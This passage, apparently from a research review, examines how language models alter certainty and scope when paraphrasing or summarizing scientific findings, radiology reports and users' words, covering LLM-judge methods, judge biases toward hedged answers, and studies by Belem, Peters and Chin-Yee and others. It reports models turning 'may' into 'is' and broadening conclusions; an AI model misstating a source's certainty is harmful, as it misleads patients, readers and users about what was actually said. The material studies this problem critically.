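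This is how entailment should behave, but entailment models learn from labelled examples and don't always follow the logic. Direct tests of whether they respond to a removed hedge are hard to find. One would be easy to build from pairs of claims that differ only in the hedge, similar to the pairs researchers use to test stored notes.

The nearest evidence is about a cruder measure, semantic similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Belem and colleagues measured the similarity between their 400 findings and versions they had deliberately strengthened or weakened. For both kinds of version, the median similarity was close to 1, the maximum. A high similarity score is therefore not evidence that a restatement kept the speaker's certainty.

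### Asking a model to compare the two texts

Because scorers have trouble with one text at a time, Belem and colleagues compare the original and the restatement directly. They begin with a definition. Let c(text) be the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. The change in a single restatement is then

δ = c(restatement) − c(original)

If δ is above zero, the restatement inflates the claim, and if δ is below zero, it deflates it. The certainty distortion rate then becomes

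CD = (number of restatements with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (number of restatements)

CD splits into an upward part (the share with δ > 0) and a downward part (the share with δ < 0). The inflation-to-deflation ratio is the upward part divided by the downward part.

Belem and colleagues estimate δ directly, without calculating c for either text, by using an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini. The prompt contains two worked examples and the two texts, labeled "Text A" and "Text B" with no sign of which came first. The judge has to decide which text presents its main finding more confidently. It writes out its reasoning and then picks one of five answers: clearly A, slightly A, no clear difference, slightly B or clearly B.

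LLM judges can favour a text because of its position, so the researchers run every comparison twice with the order swapped. They convert the answers to a scale from −2 (the original is clearly more certain) to +2 (the restatement is clearly more certain) and combine them cautiously:

| First order | Swapped order | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement clearly more certain | Restatement clearly more certain | +2 |
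| Restatement clearly more certain | Restatement slightly more certain | +1 |
| No clear difference | No clear difference | 0 |
| Restatement slightly more certain | Original slightly more certain | 0, as a tie |

The two orders gave conflicting answers fairly often, for 7% to 13% of scientific paraphrases and 10% to 18% of findings rewritten as news, depending on which model had written the restatements. Belem and colleagues passed the conflicting cases to a stronger model, GPT-5.1. It called half of them ties, 11% decreases and 4% increases, and also gave conflicting answers on 34%. Counting all the conflicting cases as ties looks reasonable, though it may hide a few real shifts.

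The researchers also tested an earlier version of the judge, which had only three possible answers, on 100 weakened findings, 100 strengthened findings and 100 rewordings meant to keep the same certainty.

| What the edit did | Judged less certain | Judged more certain | Tie | Conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened the finding | 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Strengthened the finding | 0 | 91 | 3 | 6 |
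| Kept the same certainty | 4 | 9 | 62 | 25 |

This is much better than the single-text scorers did on strengthened findings. The judge's weakness shows in the last row, where it reported a shift in 13 of the 100 pairs that should have had none. This seems to be partly because the judge reasoned before answering. Without that step, it reported only 4 false shifts but also missed more real ones. But some of the 13 may be real shifts. When three researchers checked a sample of the edited pairs by hand, they agreed well on which findings were stronger or weaker but poorly on which were the same.

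### What low agreement between people implies

Deliberate edits by two language models are easier to judge than ordinary paraphrases, so Belem and colleagues also compared the final version of the judge with human raters on 240 pairs, each made up of a scientific finding and a restatement of it. They recruited 138 English-speaking adults in the United States, all with at least an undergraduate degree, and kept 129 after checks on attention and effort. Each person rated 20 pairs on the same five-point scale, so about 11 people rated each pair.

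The participants agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Pei and Jurgens had reached 0.67 for ratings of single sentences, but they gave their annotators an hour of training, kept only those who agreed with the researchers' labels, and then held several rounds of practice and discussion. Their higher figure shows that people can learn to apply a shared standard, but ordinary readers may not already have one.

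With so little agreement, no single person's ratings can serve as the right answer. Belem and colleagues compared each participant's ratings with the average of the others, and compared the judge's ratings with the same kind of average. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The judge scored 0.47 and the average participant 0.34. The retrained single-text scorer was about 0.16 below the judge.

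It is fair to conclude that one run of this judge is at least as useful as one more participant, and it costs far less. This doesn't mean that the judge understands certainty better than people do. Personal quirks and lapses of attention pull an individual's ratings away from the average, so the ratings of a judge that gives steady answers will often be closer to the average than an individual's for that reason alone.

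A group of people would be a stronger standard than a single rater. If one rating has a reliability of about 0.25, the usual formula for averaging raters gives the mean of 11 ratings a reliability of about 0.78. The average is therefore fairly reliable even though individuals disagree, and a study with enough money could use panels of about ten people to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

Low agreement also affects the rates, because noisy ratings push CD up. This is probably one reason certainty differed in 60% of pairs in Wührl and colleagues' study, where raters scored each text separately. Belem and colleagues used a judge that compares texts directly and counts conflicts as ties, and found a change in only 24% of human-written news versions from the same source dataset. The samples aren't identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Rates from different methods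 shouldn't be compared as if they measured the same thing.

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in how people read a sentence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence of a statement as a spread of readings instead of a single number. It uses a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The mean, a ÷ (a + b), is the average reading, and a larger a + b means closer agreement among readers. With a = 7 and b = 3, readers on average take the statement as 70% likely to be true, but their readings vary a lot. With a = 70 and b = 30, the average is the same and nearly all readings are close to it.

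Yeh and colleagues designed this method for a model's own answers, and their system uses language models in place of readers, but the idea also suits restatements well. If a user says that something is "likely" and the assistant writes "70% likely", the average reading may hardly change while the spread of readings shrinks, because the assistant has removed room for interpretation that the user left. A judge that reports only which text sounds more certain could miss this change.

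### Judges that respond to the wrong thing

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models sets of simulated probabilities and asked them to choose a matching phrase, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models generally chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the probabilities. They did much worse when asked to describe how uncertain a prediction was. Choosing a phrase for a number is a different task from comparing two texts, but a judge that returns the same answer every time could also be wrong.

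There is more worrying evidence that hedges distort how LLM judges rate other qualities. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to answers to quiz questions, without changing whether the answers were right. Five language models, given the right answers, then marked each response as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o recognized 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they had no such phrase, 91.2% when they had a confident one, and only 73.7% when they had a hedge.

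The phrases barely affected the human markers, whose accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. The bias also varied between models and tasks. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more likely to accept GPT-4's correct answers when they contained a hedge, and GPT-4o was much more consistent when choosing the better of two answers. All five models are now old, and newer judges may have less of this bias.

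A certainty judge is supposed to respond to hedges, so this result doesn't count directly against Belem and colleagues' method. It is a bigger problem for anyone who asks a model which of two summaries is *better*. In the same study, Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers alone reduced that to 22.8%. A developer who uses such a judge to pick summaries could select the ones that omit the user's "might".

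A certainty judge's score can still reflect changes other than certainty. In one finding from Belem and colleagues' data, the scientists write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to show convincingly that members of one profession match faces more accurately. A language model rewrote this using the phrases "notable breakthrough" and "unparalleled precision". The judge gave the new version +2, the highest score for inflation. The new version does drop a hedge, but much of the change is hype. Wührl and colleagues treat certainty as one of four things that can change when someone reports a finding, along with causality, generalization and sensationalism, meaning language meant to excite the reader. A single question about confidence can mix all four.

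It can also be unclear which claim the judge should assess. A radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a model simplified this to "It is difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid around the heart". The judge gave this +2 as well. The new sentence is more direct about the difficulty, but it doesn't make fluid sound any more likely. If anything, fluid sounds more likely in the radiologist's wording. The final rates don't show cases like this, which is a good reason to publish the judge's reasoning and check samples of it by hand.

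Judges sometimes favour text from their own model family, and GPT-5.4-mini was judging restatements by GPT models, including its own. Belem and colleagues checked for this bias with the retrained scorer, which is based on a much older model. It ranked the GPT models in the same order as GPT-5.4-mini did, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for their results.

### Turning judgments into rates

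Suppose a judge compares two sets of 100 restatements with their originals:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated | 30 | 20 |
| Deflated | 15 | 20 |
| No change | 55 | 60 |
| CD | 45% | 40% |
| Inflation-to-deflation ratio | 2 | 1 |

The second set misreports the speaker's certainty in 40 cases, which someone who looked only at the ratio might miss. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out for the people involved. If a summary turns one user's suspicion into a diagnosis, it doesn't help that user when another summary turns someone else's allergy into a possible allergy.

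The ratio is also unreliable when changes are rare. Three inflated restatements and one deflated one give a ratio of 3, which could easily be chance. False alarms can distort the ratio too. Suppose a fairly faithful model inflates 5 claims in 100, deflates 5 and leaves 90 unchanged, and the judge makes errors at the rates found in the test of the earlier version. The judge would detect most of the 10 real changes, but it would also report about 8 false increases and 4 false decreases among the other 90 claims. The CD would be about 21% and the ratio about 1.5, although the true figures are 10% and 1.

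The final version of the judge may be more accurate, and 9 false increases against 4 false decreases are too few to prove that it tends to err toward increases. The calculation still shows that a ratio of 1.5 means much less for a model with a low CD than for one with a high CD. Anyone who uses such a judge should also run it on restatements known to keep the original certainty, and report how many it flags.

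CD also counts every change equally, whether "may" becomes "might" or "is". Belem and colleagues tried a stricter count that included only the "clearly" answers. For scientific findings that five models rewrote as news, CD fell from 44–75% to 4–16%. The measured size of the problem therefore depends heavily on how small a change one counts, but even under the stricter count, four of the five models inflated certainty more often than they deflated it.

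### Longer texts

Comparing two whole documents is harder because the judge first has to find the matching claims. For academic abstracts, Belem and colleagues had the judge list the claims that the two texts shared and compare the certainty of each. For radiology reports, they had it compare the restatement with the original sentence by sentence. The judge was told to answer "not applicable" if the restatement contained something that wasn't in the original, so that invented content wouldn't count as a change in certainty.

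The evidence for this version is weaker. The researchers built 160 pairs of radiology sentences with known changes in certainty. The judge generally followed these changes but was less reliable on subtle ones. However, the researchers had used the same pairs to improve the prompt, and they used no independent raters. They made no such set for the abstracts, and they describe their results for whole documents as initial evidence.

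Matching claims one by one can also miss a hedge that stands in its own sentence. Suppose a user writes, "The new drug is causing my headaches. Then again, I've only been taking it for two days." If the assistant stores only the first sentence, the shared claim has the same wording in both texts. A judge that compares only shared claims may report no change, although the user's doubt is gone.

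## Do language models overstate the documents they rewrite and summarize?

Language models often overstate documents when they rewrite or summarize them, but the rate depends heavily on the model, the kind of text and what counts as overstatement. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. One measured how often summaries of research papers made broader claims than the papers did, and the other measured how rewriting scientific and radiology texts changed the certainty they expressed. Neither study used messages people had typed to an assistant about themselves, so their rates are only a rough guide to how often models overstate what users say.

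### Broader conclusions in research summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the texts they summarized. The texts were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals such as Nature, and 100 full articles on clinical studies. Coders looked for three signs of wide scope in each text's conclusions:

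- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- the present tense, because "the treatment reduces pain" seems to cover future patients, while "the treatment reduced pain" describes the people in the trial
- a recommendation, such as "doctors should offer this therapy"

A text counted as broad if it had at least one of these signs, and narrow otherwise. A summary counted as an overgeneralization if it was broad and its source was narrow. The coders didn't assess whether the broader claim was justified. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, independently coded 100 of them, and agreement was high (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

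One abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In the summary by Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, dulaglutide became "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the dose, the duration and the placebo comparison, and added a claim about safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

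The six newer models summarized only the 100 medical abstracts, of which 80 were narrow and 20 were broad. With a plain request for a summary, the results were:

| Model | Broad summaries, of 100 | Narrow abstracts made broad, of 80 | Broad abstracts made narrow, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | 5 |
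| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 3 |

Peters and Chin-Yee say that overgeneralization was far more frequent than the reverse. The raw counts make the imbalance look larger than it was, because the models had four times as many abstracts to broaden as to narrow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to balanced, broadening 18% of the narrow abstracts and narrowing 15% of the broad ones. The corresponding figures were 60% and 15% for ChatGPT-4o and 89% and 10% for Llama 3.3, so those two models clearly leaned towards broader claims.

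The study also reports that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. On the same medical abstracts, Llama 2 wrote 51 broad summaries and Llama 3.3 wrote 89. Claude's count rose from 19 with Claude 2 to 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the trend isn't uniform, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 and the later ChatGPT-4.5 wrote only 41.

All ten models are now outdated, and there is little evidence on their successors. In the survey on generics, Peters and colleagues asked two later models how best to word a finding about a treatment. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people, while DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly chose "this study suggests". However, choosing a wording in a survey is a different task from summarizing a paper.

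The publicity for the study overstated its findings. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure applies only to Llama 3.3 when it was prompted to avoid inaccuracies, and the coders judged the breadth of its conclusions, not their accuracy.

### Does a change of tense mislead readers?

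The study's main figures depend largely on tense. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the changes by type for the four older models. In every condition, the number of summaries that became broad equals the number that moved from the past to the present tense. This probably follows from the definitions. A generic has to be in the present tense, so a past-tense conclusion can't become one without changing tense.

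Some of these changes look trivial. One abstract said that bariatric surgery, compared with no surgery, "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers and deaths among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed "was" to "is" and kept the population and the comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee list this as an overgeneralization, along with the dulaglutide summary, which left out far more.

In Peters and colleagues' survey, people and the two chatbots rated past-tense findings an average of 0.36 points less widely applicable than generics on the five-point scale. The difference was larger among psychologists and biomedical researchers than among laypeople, for whom it was about a quarter of a point, according to a rough calculation from the published coefficients. Peters and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with laypeople found no difference between generics and past-tense claims, although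 people did read generics more broadly than claims with a quantifier.

A change of tense alone therefore seems to mislead lay readers only slightly, if at all. The past tense can also mislead. One survey participant pointed out that "was effective" could mean that the treatment no longer works.

But the summaries rarely changed only the tense. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo changed 41 of the 200 abstracts from past to present tense and turned non-generic claims into generics in 51. The totals for the newer models don't separate summaries that dropped a dose or a patient group from those that only changed a verb, so a figure such as ChatGPT-4o's 48 is best read as an upper limit on serious scope widening.

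These figures are also a poor measure of expressed certainty, because many of the broad summaries contained hedges. For example, one study reported that coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The summary applies the finding more widely but states it less firmly.

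### Are expert summaries a fair baseline?

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human experts. NEJM Journal Watch, in which medical experts summarize new studies for clinicians, had covered all 100 of the full articles. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the 600 model summaries of the same articles as in the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

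The odds of a broad summary are the share of summaries that are broad divided by the share that are narrow. An odds ratio of 4.85 therefore doesn't mean that models overgeneralized five times as often. If 30% of expert summaries were broad, that ratio would put the models at about 68%, a little over twice the experts' share.

The ratio also pools models with very different results, from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its programming interface to 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts. The result therefore shows that some widely used models in 2024 and 2025 were much less careful than medical experts, but it doesn't give a general rate for models compared with people.

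Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that the experts were writing for other experts, and that university press officers may exaggerate more. Other evidence about human writers supports their point, since most of the tweets that Wührl and colleagues studied made broader claims than the papers did. NEJM Journal Watch is a good target for a model because it shows what careful people can achieve, but it is a poor estimate of the average human summary.

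The psychologist Matt Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, also objects to using the abstracts as a baseline. He argues that abstracts are deliberately restrained, that scientists generalize much more freely in their discussion sections, and that readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. On this view, the study measures how closely models keep to a text but can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. When he tried the study's prompts on the study itself, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the overgeneralizations did not reliably appear, though he calls this test anecdotal.

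Grawitch is right that the coding can't separate a reasonable inference from an unreasonable one. But someone who asks what a paper found can't tell which generalizations came from its authors and which the model added, so the model misreports the authors even when its inference is reasonable.

The abstract is also probably not the most cautious part of a paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The discussion had the weakest claims in six of the journals, but the sections differed little in the humanities and social science journals.

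Thelwall relied on one model's ratings of one publisher's journals and didn't compare them with human ratings. The finding concerns strength rather than scope, so it addresses only part of Grawitch's objection. If the finding holds more widely, a model that summarizes an abstract faithfully may still overstate the paper.

### Certainty in rewritten sentences

*From 'May' to 'Is'*, by Belem and colleagues, measured certainty directly. Five models rewrote 397 single-sentence scientific findings, once as a paraphrase and once as a sentence for the New York Times. They also rewrote 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, once as a paraphrase and once in simpler language. The LLM judge described earlier then compared each rewrite with its original.

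| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Average CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 49.4% |

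Most of these changes are small, and the rates for news are far lower if only clear differences count.

News rewriting changed certainty the most. One original said that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can be used to make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude, Gemini and Qwen changed this to "have discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano kept the original wording. Paraphrasing also removed hedges. One paper said that the happiness response to having a child "may be" strongest when the event is first experienced, but Gemini wrote that it "is" strongest.

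Belem and colleagues suggest that models distorted radiology less than science because they know nothing about the particular patient, but may have seen many confident statements of similar scientific claims. A simpler explanation is that the prompts differed, which may account for the gap as much as the subject does. The prompt for scientific paraphrases told the models to avoid copying phrases from the original, which discourages them from keeping hedges such as "may suggest". The radiology paraphrase prompt had no such rule, and the simplification prompt told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

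The radiology rates also depend on how the researchers chose the 800 sentences. Most sentences in such reports are plain descriptions ("the right lung is clear"), so the researchers selected half of the sample for containing uncertainty. Ordinary reports would contain fewer hedges for the models to drop.

### More inflation than deflation, with exceptions

For most of the five models, inflation was more common than deflation:

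| Model | Inflation-to-deflation ratio, science | Inflation-to-deflation ratio, radiology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.6 |

GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 strengthened and weakened scientific findings about equally often, and Llama 3.3 weakened radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them. The radiology result may depend on the judge. When Belem and colleagues repeated the scoring with the retrained single-text scorer, it rated 11.8% of Llama 3.3's radiology paraphrases as stronger than the originals and only 1.2% as weaker, even though it is poor at detecting increases. The two measures disagree so much about direction that neither is firm evidence that the model is cautious.

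How much a sentence can be strengthened or weakened depends on how certain it was to begin with. To check whether this explained the imbalance, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the originals with the most certain quarter. On scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4-nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain originals, and the models weakened 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. In radiology, the models strengthened 25% to 30% of the uncertain sentences and generally weakened fewer than 16% of the certain ones, though Llama 3.3 was again an exception.

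The rate for the least certain originals is the most relevant to a user who writes "I think the drug might be causing my headaches", because that message is much more like those tentative sentences than like an average research finding. The comparison is still indirect, since scientists hedge in a conventional written style and users don't.

Some models also strengthened sentences that were already confident. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so for about 20% of the most certain scientific findings. One finding reported a "statistically significant difference" between two groups of patients, and Claude called one group's scores "substantially superior". A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, but it can be very small.

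### Why the human news figure isn't a fair benchmark

The judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of the human-written news sentences that matched the same scientific findings, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models' news rewrites. These figures alone don't establish that models distort certainty two or three times as often as journalists do.

Belem and colleagues warn against this because the journalists had other goals and may have had more context. A journalist who has read the whole paper or spoken to its authors may have good reasons to state a finding more or less firmly than the original sentence did, whereas the models had only that sentence and an instruction to write for a newspaper.

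The study also used only news sentences that people had rated as close in content to the paired scientific finding. This selection would have removed many of the news sentences that had drifted furthest from the paper, but the models' rewrites were not filtered this way. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences with the same instructions.

### Larger models

Belem and colleagues also tested larger versions of three of the models on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. The table gives the share of sentences that each model made more or less certain.

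| Model | News, more certain | News, less certain | Radiology, more certain | Radiology, less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
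| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Larger models do not always preserve certainty more faithfully. In the Claude family, the CD for news fell from 74.8% with the smallest model to 55.7% with the largest, but the CD for radiology barely changed. GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher CD for news than GPT-5.4-nano. In the Claude and Gemini comparisons, the larger models are also newer versions, so something other than size may have caused Claude's improvement.

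Belem and colleagues describe their results as "a general bias toward inflating expressed certainty". Inflation was more common overall, but a model's direction on one task is a poor guide to its direction on another. In the table, GPT-5.4 weakened about twice as many findings as it strengthened when rewriting them as news, and GPT-5.4-mini also tended to weaken them. Both models had a strong tendency to inflate certainty in radiology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 weakened radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them, but strengthened news findings more often than it weakened them.

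These models are more recent than those in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, but their developers have since released newer ones. Llama 3.3 dates from 2024 and Qwen3 8B from 2025, and neither was ever among the strongest models. The results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the best available evidence about current assistants.

### Whole abstracts and reports

People usually ask a model to restate more than one sentence, so Belem and colleagues had the five original models paraphrase 500 research abstracts and summarize each in one sentence. The models also paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 radiology reports.

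| Model | Abstracts, CD | Abstracts, inflation-to-deflation ratio | Radiology reports, CD | Radiology reports, inflation-to-deflation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 15.0% | 3.1 | 2.0% | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8% | 11.3 | 3.4% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.8% | 10.8 | 4.1% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.4% | 6.3 | 5.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.8% | 3.6 | 4.5% | 0.9 |

These rates are lower than those for single sentences, but they are per claim rather than per document. If a model restates five claims and has an independent 20% chance of changing the certainty of each, there is a 67% chance that it changes at least one. The radiology rates are low partly because most sentences in a findings section express no doubt that a model could remove.

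All five models lean towards inflation much more on abstracts than on single sentences, even the two that were balanced on single sentences. This may be because summarizing strengthens claims more than paraphrasing does, but the judge for whole documents is less well tested, especially on abstracts. The direction is believable because it held for all five models, but human raters need to confirm the size of the ratios, such as the 11.3 for Claude.

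### Repeated rewriting

Text often passes through a model more than once, as when someone has it summarize a report, turn the summary into an email, and then shorten the email. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase a sentence and then repeatedly paraphrase its own output, until it had produced five versions. They compared every version with the original sentence.

For scientific findings, almost all of the change came in the first paraphrase. For radiology sentences, the share that models strengthened kept growing, rising by another 13 to 20 percentage points after the first paraphrase. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had strengthened 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share of weakened sentences stayed roughly flat, and below 15% for every model except Llama 3.3.

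One chain began with "There could be tiny pleural effusions", meaning small amounts of fluid around the lungs. A later version said that they "may be present", and a still later one said that they "are present". These changes are easy to miss because each version is close to the one before it. Radiology sentences that became more certain than their source rarely went back, whereas those that became less certain were more likely to end up too strong.

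The radiology sentences contained 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 for the scientific findings, partly because the radiology sentences were deliberately chosen for their uncertainty. The models therefore had more markers to remove at each step. Belem and colleagues present this as a possible contributor to the difference in results, since the two sets of texts differ in many other ways.

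Earlier studies used the same "telephone game" design to study other qualities of text. Jérémy Perez and colleagues, in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2025), tracked toxicity, sentiment and length through chains of model output. Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tracked facts and meaning through repeated translation. Research on people shows that repeated retelling preserves some features of a story and changes others. None of this work isolates expressed certainty, so it is unknown whether the same radiology sentences would drift in the same direction if a chain of people paraphrased them.

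### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies give opposite results on temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable next word, which is called greedy decoding, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable words more often.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend low temperatures for important summaries. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding raised CD by 9% to 20% compared with sampling at temperature 1, and most of the additional changes were increases in certainty.

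Both results could be right, because the studies used different models and tasks and measured different things. A model's most probable wording could keep the past tense of a medical abstract and still replace "may be" with "is". Neither study tested that explanation. On the present evidence, a low temperature may help preserve scope, but it isn't a safe way to preserve certainty. Most chat assistant users can't change the setting.

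The studies also rank Claude models differently. In Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study, Claude models broadened conclusions the least. In Belem and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the second-highest CD for news and the most lopsided ratio for abstracts. The results don't directly contradict each other, because Haiku is Anthropic's small model and Peters and Chin-Yee tested the mid-sized Sonnet. But they show that Peters and Chin-Yee's recommendation to use Claude for scientific summaries can't be extended to every Claude model or to expressed certainty.

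Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B, which makes their results easier to compare. It broadened 71 of the 80 narrow medical abstracts, the worst result in that study. On single scientific findings, it often changed the certainty, but it lowered it as often as it raised it. Checking only one of these measures would therefore mislead a developer about the other.

### Plain-language summaries of medical reviews

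Reviews by Cochrane, an international organization that assesses medical research, would be well suited to testing whether models overstate documents. Each review includes a summary for the public and grades the certainty of its evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Cochrane's guidance matches these grades to particular words, such as "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low. If a model changed "may reduce pain" to "reduces pain", it would present low-certainty evidence as high-certainty, and a checker could catch the error by looking up the grade.

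Studies that compare the wording with the grade are hard to find. The nearest is a blinded trial, *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025). ChatGPT-4o summarized 18 reviews from their abstracts, and two members of a Cochrane editorial group checked its summaries and the published human ones against Cochrane's guidance. They judged the limitations of the evidence to be described well enough in 64% of their assessments of ChatGPT's summaries and 36% of their assessments of the human ones.

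This is limited evidence against the idea that models always drop caveats more readily than people do. Both checkers were co-authors of the study. A summary can also describe the limitations properly and still have "reduces" where the review had "may reduce". The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds because early versions led ChatGPT to leave things out or change their meaning, and they note that the human authors may not have followed the same guidance. The trial shows what an outdated model could do with careful instructions, and a patient who pastes in an abstract and asks for a simple version may get something worse.

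Other results are less favourable. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues cite a feasibility study in which Claude's plain-language summaries of evidence reviews were less accurate than human ones and conveyed nuances of interpretation less well. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models summarizing medical evidence sometimes overstated the results and sometimes made them more ambiguous than the evidence.

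Much of the research on plain language summaries concerns how easy they are to read. For example, *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries* (Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan, 2025) examined whether ChatGPT could improve the readability and linguistic characteristics of Cochrane's cancer summaries. *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness* (Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues, 2026) presents models that sort these summaries as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear, which may be useful for checking certainty. Running a reliable classifier of this kind before and after a rewrite would catch an inconclusive summary that had become conclusive, but it would miss smaller changes, such as "may" becoming "probably".

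## What happens to a user's own words in conversation and editing?

No published study appears to have measured the certainty of users' chat messages against that of an assistant's restatements. Belem and colleagues made this comparison only for research findings and radiology reports. The closest evidence on users' own remarks comes from *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), which describes hedged remarks turning into confident facts in stored memories.

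Studies of live conversation and editing measure things such as how often a chatbot paraphrases the user or which side of a debate a rewritten post supports. They show that assistants restate people's words very often and sometimes change the meaning. A few include examples of certainty inflation, but none reports how often it happens.

### Reflective summaries in chat

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, and it flagged a reflective summary in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages.

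Under the coding instructions, a message counts if the assistant restates what the user said to show understanding, often with a phrase such as "it sounds like". Summaries the user asked for don't count, nor do interpretations that add new content or go well beyond the original. The 36.3% therefore measures how often these chatbots restated what users said, but not how often they overstated it.

It doesn't show that the restatements were faithful either, because a coder looking for added content may not notice a missing "might". In one codebook example, a user describes a magnetic energy system, and the chatbot replies that the user has outlined a system that stores energy "in a stable plasma arc". If the user had only wondered whether a device could do that, the reply would overstate the user's certainty and still fit the code.

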